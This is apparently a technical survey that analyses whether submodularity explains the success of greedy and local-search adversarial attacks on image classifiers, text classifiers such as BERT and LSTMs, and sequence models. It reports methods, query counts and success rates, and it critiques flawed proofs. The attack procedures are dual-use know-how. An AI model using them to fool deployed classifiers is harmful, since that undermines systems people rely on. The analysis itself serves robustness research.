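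A weaker result is correct. Suppose that each change switches on one entry, and that the slope of the score in that entry is at least p whatever other changes the attacker has made. A full change then gains at least p − M/2. A set of s changes gains at most the sum of their slopes plus s|m|/2. If m is negative and p is greater than M/2, it follows that

γ ≥ (p − M/2)/(p + |m|/2).

With p = 2, M = 1 and m = −1, this gives γ ≥ 0.6, so greedy is guaranteed at least 45% of the optimal value. Besides smoothness, the guarantee therefore requires every change to help by more than the curvature can take away, which rules out pairs of changes that work only together.

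The paper then applies its theorem to a simple recurrent network with sigmoid or tanh activations, where m is negative. For sigmoid, it states that γ is at least

|ρ|² |∇| / [4(1 + |∇|)(1 + |∇| + ‖∇‖²)],

where |ρ| is the number of changes, |∇| is the sum of the absolute gradient entries and ‖∇‖² is the sum of their squares. For five changes with gradient entries of 0.2 each, the formula gives γ ≥ 1.42, which is impossible because γ cannot exceed 1.

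A second corollary states that the objective is fully submodular if all the network's parameters are positive. The paper presents the recurrent theorem of Lei and colleagues as a special case. But the corollary relies on the ratio m/M, which cannot prove submodularity. It also treats sigmoid and tanh as concave, but they are concave only for positive inputs, and word or event embeddings can have negative entries even when every weight is positive.

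### A greedy search guided by the gradient

Greedy is expensive for this objective, because g(S) is a maximum over all subsets of S. When greedy looks for its tenth change, the nine earlier ones have 512 subsets, and it has to try every remaining candidate with each of them. The paper's alternative uses orthogonal matching pursuit to shorten the list of candidates. At each step, it does the following:

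1. For each subset of the changes chosen so far, it makes those changes and computes the gradient of the score.
2. It keeps the few entries with the largest gradients, between two and ten in the experiments.
3. It evaluates the score for each of these candidates and adds the best one to the set.

This avoids most of the evaluations but still goes through every subset, and the attacker needs the model's parameters to compute gradients. Ranking gradients by absolute size makes sense in regression, where a coefficient can be positive or negative. But turning on a binary entry with a large negative gradient probably hurts the attack, so some of the few places on the list may go to useless candidates.

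The experiments use two datasets. The first has 29,641 sequences of 20 intrusion steps, recorded in one day on 242,467 devices, with 1,103 possible actions at each step. The classifier predicts whether the next action will be one of two especially dangerous ones, and the attacker replaces actions. The second has the records of 7,314 patients, with up to 200 visits per patient and 4,130 diagnosis codes. The classifier predicts heart failure, and the attacker adds or removes codes. The researchers ran the attacks on 1,000 held-out sequences and 500 held-out patients.

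For each dataset, the researchers trained three LSTM networks. The first was standard, and the second had only positive parameters, which the researchers take to make its objective submodular. In the third, they replaced all parameters below −1 with random positive values to make the network less smooth. The table shows each network's accuracy and the average number of changes in successful attacks, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and four candidates per step for the guided search.

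| Data and network | Accuracy | Changes, full greedy | Changes, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions, standard | 96.0% | 1.00 | 1.71 |
| Intrusions, random replacements | 96.7% | 1.20 | 1.57 |
| Intrusions, positive parameters | 88.7% | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Patients, standard | 93.2% | 1.00 | 1.92 |
| Patients, random replacements | 92.8% | 1.00 | 2.96 |
| Patients, positive parameters | 93.0% | 1.00 | 1.44 |

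Full greedy, given an hour per attack, always succeeded, while the guided search succeeded in at least 98% of cases within a minute. Stochastic greedy with four random candidates per step succeeded against the standard network for only 14% of patients. That result is little evidence about stochastic greedy as the theory describes it, because the guarantee requires about 495,000 candidates per step with 826,000 entries, five changes and ε = 0.05.

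The paper concludes that a classifier with a smoother, more concave score is easier to attack because its objective is closer to submodular. The results hardly test this explanation, because full greedy needed about one change in every case, and the first greedy step finds the best single change whatever the function's submodularity ratio γ. The ratio matters only when an attack needs several changes.

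The guided search comes closer to full greedy on the networks with positive parameters, which suggests that their gradients are a better guide to the most effective single change. Random replacements, which should have made the search harder, made it slightly easier on the intrusion data and much harder on the patient data. The paper attributes the difference to the data. The submodularity of the positive networks is also doubtful, since an LSTM's gates can produce increasing returns even when all parameters are positive.

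A classifier can be hard to fool even when near-optimal attacks on it are easy to find. Suppose a linear classifier responds so weakly that the best ten changes raise the target's probability only from 0.10 to 0.12. Its log-odds are modular, so greedy finds the best attack, but that attack still fails. Conversely, another classifier may change its decision only when two particular words change together. Greedy may never find that pair, but an attacker who finds it needs only two changes. In the experiments, full greedy fooled all three networks with about one change, so by that measure they were almost equally easy to fool.

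The researchers also looked for a single set of entries to attack many inputs, by summing the inputs' objectives. The γ of such a sum is at least the lowest γ of its terms. The search selected five intrusion actions and seven diagnosis codes, and the paper reports an "interesting overlapping" with the entries to which the classifier is most sensitive. Three of the actions and five of the codes were in the more sensitive half, but this is weak evidence because random selection would put half of them there on average. Two of the actions and three of the codes were in the most sensitive 12%, which is less likely by chance.

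### Later work on categorical data

Categorical data takes its values from a fixed list, like the actions and diagnosis codes above. *Towards Understanding the Robustness Against Evasion Attack on Categorical Data* (Bao, Han et al., ICLR 2022) studies how to certify that no successful attack exists. It notes that certification is also NP-hard in general and proposes an efficient greedy exploration of the possible attacks. A low γ is a more serious problem for certification than for attacks. A successful greedy attack proves that a classifier is vulnerable whatever the value of γ, but a failed one proves that it is safe only if something limits how much better the best attack could be. If the k largest single gains add up to 0.06 and γ is at least 0.5, no k changes can gain more than 0.12, but if γ could be 0, the single gains set no limit.

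*Towards Efficient and Domain-Agnostic Evasion Attack with High-Dimensional Categorical Inputs* (Bao, Han and colleagues, 2023) addresses the computation needed to search all subsets. Its attack, FEAT, needs computation that grows in proportion to the number of changed features, while the computation for the 2019 and 2020 attacks grows geometrically. The preprint reports that, on four datasets, FEAT used between a tenth and a third of the computation of earlier methods and changed fewer features. The theoretical guarantee is an upper bound on expected regret, which is how far the attack falls short of the best choice. The bound requires the classifier to be Lipschitz-smooth, which limits how fast its output or slope can change.

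*AdvCat* (2022), which shares authors with the 2020 paper, notes that most attacks on categorical data need either the model's parameters or detailed knowledge of the field. It describes that paper's full greedy search as an exception.

Other researchers replace the discrete search. *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2023) turns it into a continuous problem that gradient methods can solve. *Attack-free Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Robustness on Categorical Data* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2024) assesses a classifier without running an attack, by measuring its sensitivity to each feature and examining its decision boundary. This avoids the question of whether greedy search found the best attack, but it does not produce a specific input that fools the classifier.

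### The submodularity index and local search

The submodularity index λ, which Zhou and Spanos introduced in 2016, measures violations by subtraction. For pairs of items, it is the lowest value of

f(x | A) + f(y | A) − [f(A ∪ {x, y}) − f(A)]

over all sets A and items x and y. The expression equals the gain from y before x joins the set, minus its gain afterwards. By convention the minimum also includes single items, for which the shortfall is 0, so λ is 0 for a submodular function and negative otherwise. In the two-pixel example of Moon and colleagues, λ is about −0.87. Unlike γ, the index does not require f to be monotone, but it changes with the units of f, so doubling the loss doubles λ.

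Moon and colleagues use λ to repair the proof that local search reaches a third of the best value. If S is the set where the search stops and C is the best set, then for a non-negative objective

2F(S) + F(V \ S) ≥ F(C) + ξλ.

The proof follows the one for submodular functions and subtracts a penalty wherever that proof uses diminishing returns. Adding one item to a set can raise another item's gain by at most |λ|, so adding M items can raise it by at most M|λ|. The multiplier ξ adds up all these penalties.

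For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 colour values, suppose that S and C each contain half of the values and share a quarter of them. The penalties are then:

| Step in the proof | Multiples of \|λ\| |
|---|---|
| Removing the items of S that are not in C, one at a time | 294,528 |
| Adding the items of C that are not in S, one at a time | 294,528 |
| Comparing S ∪ C with the complement of S | 1,179,648 |
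| Comparing S ∩ C with the rest of C | 589,824 |
| Total, ξ | 2,358,528 |

With λ = −0.00001, the bound falls by about 24. If the highest possible loss is 10, the right-hand side is negative, so every set satisfies the inequality.

Even a linear classifier can have a λ of this size. Suppose that raising any one of the 3,072 values changes the log-odds of the wrong class by 0.0065, with half the values increasing it and half decreasing it. Together they can move the log-odds from −10 to 10. Local search on the cross-entropy loss finds the best set, which has a loss of 10. But the curvature of the loss alone gives λ ≈ −0.00001, and with S = C the multiplier is 1,536², or about 2.36 million. The resulting penalty of 25 exceeds the loss of 10, so the bound guarantees nothing even though local search finds the best set.

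Larger blocks of pixels do not reduce the penalty if together they can move the log-odds over the same range. Moon and colleagues start their search on CIFAR-10 with squares of 4 × 4 pixels, which gives 192 blocks. The multiplier falls to 96² = 9,216, but each block has 16 times the effect, so |λ| grows by a factor of about 256 and the penalty is still 25. If all the changes together move the log-odds only from −2 to 2, the penalty falls to 1 and the bound becomes positive. However, it guarantees a loss of only 0.38, which is less than the unaltered image's loss of 0.69.

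The bound can be informative when the ground set is small and the changes interact weakly. With 20 blocks and the same proportions as in the table, ξ is 95. If the best loss is 10 and λ is −0.02, the guaranteed loss is at least 2.7, compared with 3.3 for a submodular function. For full-size images, the evidence that local search works comes from experiments. Moon and colleagues found that local search reached slightly higher losses than a white-box gradient attack on 100 CIFAR-10 images.

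Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for their local search on text, using the smaller of two penalties. The first is ξλ. The second replaces the pairwise penalties for adding the items of C with fewer pairwise penalties and a single index for the whole group. This helps when the group as a whole departs less from diminishing returns than one would expect from its pairs.

Their convention of giving the value 0 to every set with two substitutes for the same word also makes λ very negative. Suppose the best attack C replaces a word that has three substitutes. Adding either or both of the other two substitutes to C reduces the value to 0. The expression for λ is then 0 + 0 − 0 − f(C), so λ is at most −f(C). The same happens if C replaces two words that have two substitutes each. Once the search has changed any word, both penalties are at least f(C), and the guaranteed value is zero or less.

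Liu and colleagues nevertheless report a lower bound "very close to 0.5" for one sentence from a film review, and conclude that local search is almost sure to succeed on it. They calculated λ by enumerating all adversarial versions of the sentence, which suggests that they left out the forbidden sets that their proof includes. The enumeration also revealed the best attack, so they could learn nothing more about that sentence from the bound. When they ran local search, it came close to the best score.

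### Small errors in the objective

Greedy search can perform poorly on an objective whose values are close to those of a submodular function. Suppose an attacker may make 1,000 changes, chosen from 1,000 helpful ones worth 1 each and 1,000 useless ones. The score the attacker sees is 1% too high for sets with up to 50 helpful changes and 1% too low for sets with more. After greedy picks 50 helpful changes, the reported score is 50.5. Adding another helpful change would lower it to 51 × 0.99 = 50.49, while adding a useless one would leave it at 50.5. Greedy therefore adds only useless changes from then on and ends with about 5% of the best score, even though the true objective is additive.

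The error matters because it is proportional to the whole score, while greedy compares individual gains. With an error of ε, greedy can get stuck this way after about 1/(2ε) changes. An attacker who tries pairs of changes would escape in this example, since 52 helpful changes give a reported score of 51.48.

Horel and Singer (2016), in *Maximization of Approximately Submodular Functions*, show that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a good solution in other cases. They assume that each reported value is within a factor of 1 − ε to 1 + ε of a submodular function's value. With n items and ε above about 1/√n, an algorithm may need exponentially many queries to find a good set. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√n is 1.8%. If at most k items can be chosen and ε is below 1/k, a constant-factor guarantee is possible. An attacker who replaces five words can therefore tolerate much larger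 errors than one who sets thousands of pixels.

The 2020 KDD paper cites this fragility as a reason to use γ, which concerns gains instead of values. But a black-box attacker has to calculate the gains from reported values. In Liu and colleagues' example at the start of this section, a service that rounds its probabilities to four decimal places would report 0.0000 before and after both substitutions. Greedy would then have no basis for its first choice, even though the ratio of the true gains is 0.74.

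## Attack experiments on image and text classifiers

Three studies from 2019 to 2021 tested greedy and local search on trained image and text classifiers. None of these classifiers meets the conditions under which submodularity has been correctly proved, yet the searches usually fooled them more often than earlier attacks. For images, simpler random searches have since matched or outperformed them. For text, a direct test found diminishing returns on only one input in 300.

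### From coarse blocks to single pixels

Moon and colleagues designed their image attack for a limited number of queries. It searches only the corners of the box of permitted perturbations, so the attacker chooses between two settings for each colour value and doesn't need to estimate a gradient or tune a step size.

An image still has too many values to test one by one. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the attack sets 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 values. Measuring the gain of each value once would take almost twenty times the budget of 10,000 queries.

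The attack therefore starts with whole blocks, since neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. A block is 32 × 32 pixels in one colour channel on ImageNet and 4 × 4 on CIFAR-10, which gives 192 blocks in both cases. The search then runs as follows:

1. It sets every block to −ε and divides the blocks into batches of 64.
2. In the first batch, it measures how much the loss rises when each block switches to +ε. It then adds blocks in order of gain, using lazy greedy's stored values, until no addition seems to help.
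3. It tests whether switching any of the chosen blocks back to −ε raises the loss, and does so where it helps.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for the other batches.
5. It splits every block into four smaller ones, which keep their parent's setting, and goes through the batches again.

Most attacks succeed before the blocks become very small. If half of the 192 blocks end up at +ε, one pass over the coarsest grid takes about 380 queries: 192 to measure the gains, about 95 to remeasure blocks before adding them, and 96 to test removals. The median successful attack on ImageNet took 237 queries, so at least half of the successful attacks probably never reached the second grid.

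The bound for local search applies only when the search has reached a local optimum, where no single addition or removal raises the loss. Moon and colleagues save queries by allowing only one round of additions and removals per batch, so their attack can end before reaching one. For example, a block rejected in the first batch may become useful after changes in the third, but the search doesn't test it again at that block size. The attack also ends as soon as it succeeds or the queries run out. The bound therefore doesn't apply to the reported attacks, even where its penalty for increasing returns is small.

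In the test on 100 CIFAR-10 images, greedy additions alone roughly matched a white-box attack. Local search, which can also remove items, reached slightly higher losses than that attack. Removing items thus helped a little, as expected for a non-monotone objective.

### Fewer queries than gradient estimation

The main competing black-box attacks at the time, NES and Bandits, estimate the gradient from queries. NES compares the loss at pairs of random points on opposite sides of the current image. Bandits makes better use of each query by assuming that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients.

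The table gives each attack's success rate and the average number of queries its successful attempts used. The CIFAR-10 network had been trained on adversarial examples, a defence called adversarial training. The ImageNet network, Inception v3, had no such defence. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the white-box attack. For ImageNet, ε is on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1.

| Attack setting | Moon and colleagues' attack | Bandits | NES | PGD |
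|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | 48.0%, 1,261 | 38.6%, 1,877 | 29.5%, 2,872 | 47.2% |
| ImageNet, any wrong class, ε = 0.05 | 98.5%, 722 | 94.9%, 1,030 | 80.3%, 1,660 | 99.9% |
| ImageNet, any wrong class, ε = 0.01 | 81.3%, 2,141 | 72.4%, 2,318 | 48.2%, 3,598 | 99.5% |
| ImageNet, chosen wrong class, ε = 0.05 | 99.9%, 7,485 | 92.3%, 26,421 | 99.7%, 16,284 | 100% |

Moon and colleagues' attack has a higher success rate than Bandits on ImageNet, and its lead grows from 3.6 percentage points to 8.9 as the perturbation limit ε tightens from 0.05 to 0.01. Average query counts understate its advantage, because it also succeeds on difficult images, which take more queries and raise its average. On the CIFAR-10 images where NES succeeded, Moon and colleagues' attack needed 247 queries on average, compared with 520 for Bandits and 2,872 for NES.

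On CIFAR-10, the block search also succeeded on slightly more images than PGD, which can use the network's gradients. But the difference is eight images in 1,000, and PGD ran for only 20 steps.

These comparisons test the whole attack at once. The attack differs from NES and Bandits in its restriction to corners, its use of blocks and its ranking of changes by gain, and only the ranking is related to submodularity.

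### Random squares

*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) also stays at or near the corners of the box, but it drops the ranking and picks its changes at random. It begins with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each randomly raised or lowered by ε in every colour channel. At each step, it chooses a random square, gives it a random direction in each channel, and keeps the change if the loss improves. The squares start at about 5% of the image and shrink on a fixed schedule.

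Against Inception v3, the Square Attack failed on 0.3% of images and needed 197 queries on average, while the attack by Moon and colleagues failed on 1.5% and needed 722. The median query counts differ by a larger factor, at 24 and 237. These gaps are too large for sampling error to explain, but the comparison wasn't controlled. Andriushchenko and colleagues copied the older attack's results from its original paper, which used a different software version of the network and 10,000 images instead of 1,000.

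Their own variants provide a more controlled test. All of them accept or reject random changes in the same way, and all succeed on every one of 1,000 images that a ResNet-50 network classifies. They differ in the changes that they try:

| Pixels in each change | Direction of the change | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Separate for every pixel | 401 |
| Scattered at random | The same within a colour channel | 339 |
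| Square | Separate for every pixel | 153 |
| Rectangle | The same within a colour channel | 93 |
| Square | The same within a colour channel | 73 |

Changing the shape and direction thus cuts the number of queries by a factor of 5.5 with the same search rule. In terms of set functions, choosing better items helps the attacker more here than many refinements of greedy search could. Starting with stripes also helps, since the usual random start raises the average from 73 to 91 queries.

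Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to how convolutional networks process images. These networks pass small filters over the image, and a change can affect a filter most when it covers the filter's whole window. A 3 × 3 filter fits in 16 positions within a 6 × 6 square, but only 10 within a 3 × 12 rectangle of the same area. The argument concerns the first layer of the network and does not involve diminishing returns.

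The same experiments show that a black-box attack can outperform PGD. On an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, with a limit on the total size of the change instead of each pixel's change, one run of PGD reduced accuracy to 69.2%, a hundred runs from different starting points reduced it to 36.0%, and a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. So when a black-box search beats one run of PGD, the reason may be that PGD got stuck. The Square Attack later became part of AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks for testing defences.

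### Image attacks in 2025

Oe, Yamamura and colleagues (2025) later compared five black-box attacks in *Superpixel Attack*, using 19 ImageNet classifiers, most of them built to resist adversarial examples. For each classifier, they ran every attack on the same 5,000 images and let it change each colour value by up to 4/255.

Their own attack replaces squares with superpixels, which are compact regions of similar colour. It picks a superpixel in one colour channel at random, reverses the direction of its change, and keeps the result if the loss does not fall. After trying every superpixel, it divides the image into up to four times as many superpixels. Like the attack from Moon and colleagues, it uses the corners and moves from coarse to fine regions, but it doesn't measure a batch of gains before choosing.

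The table gives the percentage of images that four of the classifiers misclassified after 1,000 queries. SignHunter, another black-box attack, repeatedly divides the image and estimates the direction of the gradient in each part.

| Classifier | Moon and colleagues' attack | Square Attack | SignHunter | Superpixel Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, undefended | 72.0 | 84.6 | 80.8 | 87.3 |
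| ResNet-50, defended | 56.6 | 56.6 | 52.5 | 60.0 |
| XCiT-S12, defended | 37.4 | 36.5 | 33.7 | 39.7 |
| Swin-L, defended | 28.2 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 29.9 |

The Superpixel Attack had the highest percentage of misclassified images on all 19 classifiers and beat the best older attack by 2.1 percentage points on average. Oe and colleagues also count images that the classifier got wrong before the attack, so their percentages are not comparable with the success rates from 2019, which cover only images that the classifier originally got right.

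With 1,000 queries, the 2019 block search beat the Square Attack on 16 classifiers, tied on one and lost on two. It won by less than one percentage point each time, but lost by 12.6 points on the undefended ResNet-50. The Square Attack had no advantage on most of the defended classifiers. Oe and colleagues did not measure how the blocks interact, so their results do not show whether submodularity explains this pattern.

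Ranking changes by gain also takes many queries at the start. The block search uses its first 64 queries to measure a batch before it chooses a single change. After 100 queries, the undefended ResNet-50 misclassified 33.9% of the images under this attack and 47.6% under the Square Attack. SignHunter was the best of the older attacks on all 19 classifiers at 100 queries, but both other methods overtook it on most of them by 1,000 queries.

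Other factors could explain some of the Superpixel Attack's lead. Oe and colleagues chose its loss, which is based on the difference in score between the true class and the highest-scoring other class, in preliminary tests, but ran the older attacks with their original settings. They also ran each attack with only one random seed. But after 1,000 queries the Superpixel Attack leads on all 19 classifiers, by 2.6 to 3.3 percentage points on the ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 networks and by 1.3 to 2.2 on the others.

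### One word at a time or several together

The text experiments are a closer test of greedy search, because word substitution naturally involves a small number of separate changes. Lei and colleagues attacked a convolutional network and an LSTM on three tasks: detecting fake news (6,336 articles), filtering spam (75,419 emails), and judging whether Yelp reviews are positive (598,000 reviews).

Their full attack first paraphrases up to 20% of the sentences, or 60% in emails, and then replaces up to 20% of the words. It reduced the classifiers' accuracy as follows:

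| Task | Convolutional network, before | After | LSTM, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 93.1% | 35.4% | 93.3% | 16.5% |
| Emails | 99.1% | 48.6% | 99.7% | 31.1% |
| Reviews | 93.6% | 23.1% | 96.4% | 30.0% |

In five of the six cases, this drop was larger than the one from an earlier greedy attack that replaced up to 50% of the words. The exception was the LSTM on reviews, where the earlier attack reduced accuracy to 24.0% in its original tests and to 29.2% with the new lists of substitutes.

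Much of the drop in accuracy comes from paraphrasing sentences. When the attacker could only replace words, up to 10% of those in a review, about 5% of attacks on the LSTM succeeded. When the attacker first paraphrased up to 60% of the sentences, almost 60% succeeded. The accuracies in the table are therefore weak evidence of how well greedy search chooses words.

Lei and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing words without any sentence paraphrasing:

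- **Score-guided greedy** tries single replacements and makes the one that raises the target class's score most.
- **The gradient method** chooses replacements with the linear approximation, without checking each one against the classifier.
- **Gradient-guided search** uses the gradient to pick the five words to which the score is most sensitive. It then tries combinations of substitutes for these words and keeps the best combination.

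With up to 20% of the words open to change, the success rates against the convolutional network were:

| Task | Score-guided greedy | Gradient method | Gradient-guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 28.4% | 12.8% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 24.9% | 3.4% | 45.3% |
| Reviews | 45.0% | 9.1% | 55.9% |

Score-guided greedy, the method closest to the theorem, did not win on any task. The gradient-guided search beat it by 11 to 20 percentage points in about a quarter of the time.

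In an April 2019 preprint, Lei and colleagues attribute part of the advantage to random variation from dropout, which they left on during the attacks. This variation hides the effect of one replacement more easily than the effect of five.

The advantage could also come from increasing returns, since a search over combinations can find words that have little effect separately but a large one together. On news, raising the limit on changes from 5% to 20% of the words lifted the greedy search's success rate only from 26.2% to 28.4%. A greedy search would stall in this way if the remaining useful changes worked only in combination, or if noise hid their gains. The paper doesn't report running the gradient-guided search with one word per round or switching off dropout, either of which would help to separate the two explanations.

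With 15 substitutes for each of five words, the search as described would have to try 16<sup>5</sup>, or about a million, combinations in every round, which would take much longer than score-guided greedy. Since the running times were short, most words must have had far fewer acceptable substitutes, or the program must have skipped many combinations.

An attack on text also has to preserve its meaning. To check this, five people each read 60 texts, half of them altered, and voted on the class of each. The majority was right for 50% of the altered news articles, 80% of the altered emails and all the altered reviews. Lei and colleagues describe the readers' performance on the original texts as similar, but a test with so few texts can rule out only large changes in meaning.

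### Changing only the search method

A word-substitution attack needs a list of substitutes, an objective, a set of constraints and a search method. Liu and colleagues took five published attacks and changed only the search method, so differences in the results come from the search. They tested 26 combinations of task, data and classifier, with 75,909 texts in total.

The local search starts with the original text and at each step makes the single insertion, deletion or exchange that raises the objective most. It stops when the attack succeeds or no such change raises the objective.

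The five attacks originally used different searches. Particle swarm optimisation and genetic algorithms keep a group of altered texts (60 in these experiments) and combine or modify them over several rounds. The other three attacks go through the words once, either from left to right or in order of estimated importance, and pick a substitute for each. The table shows success rates and average queries for six of the 26 cases.

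| Task and classifier | Original search | Original result | Local search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB), BERT | Particle swarm | 94.8%, 5,375 | 94.2%, 4,332 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, two-way LSTM | Particle swarm | 72.8%, 2,931 | 74.7%, 246 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another, simple neural network | Genetic algorithm | 33.8%, 2,989 | 42.8%, 128 |
| Film reviews (MR), BERT | Importance order | 78.6%, 128 | 92.9%, 614 |
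| News topics, character-level network | Importance order | 74.3%, 75 | 82.6%, 165 |
| Question answering, GloVe-BiDAF | Left to right | 13.9%, 32 | 22.9%, 61 |

In the main results, local search had a lower success rate in only one case, an attack on BERT, a transformer model from Google. Liu and colleagues therefore count 25 wins out of 26. One of these wins is uncertain. For BERT on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, the main results list success rates of 89.6% for local search and 89.4% for particle swarm, but the appendix lists 88.9% for local search.

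Local search has a clear lead over the genetic algorithm and the three single-pass searches, which go through the words once, in every case, ranging from 2.8 to 14.4 percentage points. It also uses fewer queries than particle swarm and the genetic algorithm. The paper describes this saving as an order of magnitude in six of eight cases, but its results show a factor of nine or more in only three. Local search needs more queries than the single-pass searches, up to 5.6 times as many.

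Worst-case guarantees do not explain all of these differences. For a monotone submodular objective with one substitute per word and no limit on the number of changed words, a single left-to-right pass and local search are both guaranteed to reach at least half of the best value. Yet in the eight cases with this kind of pass, local search fooled 3.9 to 8.9 percentage points more of the inputs.

Ordinary greedy search, which only inserts substitutes but remeasures their gains at every step, came much closer to local search. Liu and colleagues tested it in the six cases from the particle swarm attack. Local search had a higher success rate in all six, but by only 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points in five of them. In the sixth, BERT on IMDB, local search reached 94.2% and greedy search 91.2%. Local search used 6% to 42% more queries because it also tried deletions and exchanges. Most of the benefit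 in these cases therefore came from choosing the best change at each step, and only a small part from correcting earlier choices.

In one review, local search fooled the classifier with fewer word changes than a single-pass search using the same lists. The original review complains of a "poor" script, acting that "wasn't that bad" and a "pointless" story. Local search replaces "poor" with "short", "bad" with "tough" and "pointless" with "superfluous", and the classifier then labels the review positive. The single-pass search makes the same three changes, but it also turns Mel Gibson into "David Gibson" and replaces "case" with "type", neither of which the attack needed.

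An attack counts as successful here if the classifier changes its answer, even when a human reader would agree with the new answer. Three volunteers judged 100 altered sentences from each of two searches. By majority vote, 78% of the sentences from local search and 79% of those from particle swarm kept their original positive or negative sentiment. The volunteers agreed with the labels of 87% of the original sentences. The better search therefore fooled classifiers more efficiently without making the altered texts noticeably worse.

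### Direct tests of diminishing returns

In their test of 300 texts, Liu and colleagues used a different type of classifier for each of the three datasets:

| Dataset | Classifier | Texts with a submodular objective |
|---|---|---|
| AG's News, news topics | Word-level convolutional network | 0 of 100 |
| SST-2, sentences from film reviews | Two-way LSTM | 1 of 100 |
| IMDB, film reviews | BERT | 0 of 100 |

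They conclude that the objective of a word attack is almost certainly not submodular in general. This is convincing as a claim about exact submodularity. A single pair of substitutions can refute submodularity for a text, and even a sample of 100 texts with no submodular objective makes it unlikely that more than about 3% of such texts have one.

The test does not show why submodularity fails. Because the objective is a probability, even a linear classifier would fail the test if a text had two helpful substitutions that together left the probability below one half. Yet greedy search finds the best attack on a linear classifier.

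In the earlier example with gains of a few millionths, the attacker tries to make BERT label a positive film review negative by substituting "cinema" and "get". Substituting "get" alone raises the probability of a negative label by 2.92 millionths, while substituting it after "cinema" raises it by 4.77 millionths.

Log-odds remove the effect of the curve. On that scale, "get" adds 0.113 on its own and 0.165 after "cinema", an increase of almost half. If the two words had contributed independently to the log-odds, the curve would have raised the gain in probability only from 2.92 to about 3.20, so roughly 85% of the increase in that gain must come from an interaction inside BERT.

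This interaction is moderate, since the two separate gains add up to 80% of the joint gain in log-odds, compared with 74% in probability. If every set of substitutions had a ratio of at least 0.80, greedy search under a simple limit on the number of changes would be guaranteed at least 55% of the best gain. But one pair shows only that the lowest ratio is at most 0.80. A lower ratio for another pair or a larger set would weaken the guarantee. Liu and colleagues do not report how large the violations were across the 300 texts.

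The image experiments include no comparable count. Greedy and local search reach high losses on a real network, which is what matters to an attacker, but those losses don't measure how the gain from one block depends on the others. A direct test could query the network four times per pair of blocks, once for each on/off combination, record the loss and the log-odds, and report the distribution of changes in one block's gain when the other is switched on.

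The text classifiers in these studies are also much smaller than current language models. Attackers use greedy search over tokens (the pieces of words that a language model reads) against large language models too, but none of the submodularity theorems for text classifiers covers these models.

### Rival explanations for the successes

None of the three studies isolates submodularity as the cause of a successful attack. To do so, an experiment would have to vary how strongly the changes interact while keeping constant the classifier's sensitivity, the available changes and the attacker's limit. It would also need the value of the best attack, at least on small inputs, to show how close each search comes to it.

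Liu and colleagues come closest to a controlled experiment, but they vary the search method while keeping the objective fixed, so the interactions between words are the same for every search in a given case. Their results can show that local search handles these interactions better than the other methods do, but not that it would do worse if the interactions were stronger. They enumerated all altered versions for only one sentence, and local search came close to the best score on it.

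Exact submodularity can't be necessary for these attacks to succeed. Local search fooled the LSTM on 94.1% of the SST-2 texts, although only one of the 100 sampled texts had a submodular objective. It fooled BERT on 94.2% of the IMDB texts, although none of the sampled texts had one.

Mild violations of submodularity remain a possible explanation, since greedy search keeps part of its guarantee when joint gains exceed the sum of single gains by only a moderate factor. The small difference between greedy and local search in five of six cases is consistent with this. If many useful substitutions worked only in pairs, both methods would often fail to find a first substitution that helps, because each tries one change at a time.

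But a classifier may have so many weak points that even a mediocre search can fool it. Liu and colleagues left out texts of more than 100 words because they offer so many substitutions that almost any method can fool the classifier. On the shorter IMDB reviews, successful attacks by local search changed only 3.5% of the words for the LSTM and 3.8% for BERT, or about three words in a review of 80. When many different sets of three words would fool the classifier, an attack can succeed with a score far below the best possible.

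Success rates don't show this difference, because they count an attack that barely crosses the decision boundary the same as one that reaches the maximum. Researchers could measure the shortfall by dividing the score each search reaches with a fixed number of changes by the best score possible with that number. To find the best score for a text with ten editable words and three substitutes for each, they would have to check 4<sup>10</sup>, or about a million, versions, which is feasible for a small classifier. They could also calculate the submodularity ratio exactly for texts of this size and test whether greedy search does worse where the ratio is low.

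## Attacks on graphs and on training data

Instead of altering the input that a model classifies, an attacker can tamper with a few accounts in a social network, add links between web pages or slip false examples into a training set. Whether returns diminish then depends on how the effect of each change spreads through the network or the training process. The first proofs of diminishing returns in networks came from research on marketing.

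### Why influence in a network has diminishing returns

*Maximizing the Spread of Influence through a Social Network* (Kempe, Kleinberg and Tardos, 2003) asks which k people a company should give free samples to in order to win the most customers by word of mouth. In the paper's independent cascade model, each new customer gets one chance to persuade each neighbour, with a fixed probability of success. The value of a set of people is the expected number of customers when the company starts with that set.

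Suppose Ann and Bob both know Carol, and each would persuade her with probability 50%. Ann alone brings in an average of 1.5 customers, counting herself and a 50% chance of Carol, and so does Bob. Together they bring in an average of 2.75, because the chance that at least one persuades Carol is 75%. Bob therefore adds 1.5 customers on his own but only 1.25 after Ann.

To prove that this holds in every network, Kempe and colleagues imagine tossing all the coins in advance, so that each link either works or doesn't. A person becomes a customer exactly when a chain of working links leads to them from someone in the starting set. For any fixed outcome of the coins, the number of people a set reaches is a coverage function, like the one for phone masts. The expected value is an average of these functions, and averaging preserves diminishing returns. Since the expected value is also monotone, greedy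 search has its 63% guarantee, minus a small allowance for estimating the expected values by simulation.

In their linear threshold model, a person becomes a customer once the combined weight of their neighbours who are customers reaches a personal threshold. When the thresholds are fixed, returns can increase. Suppose Ann and Bob each have a weight of 0.5 with Carol:

| Carol's threshold | Bob's gain on his own | Bob's gain after Ann |
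|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 2 |
| Random, uniform between 0 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

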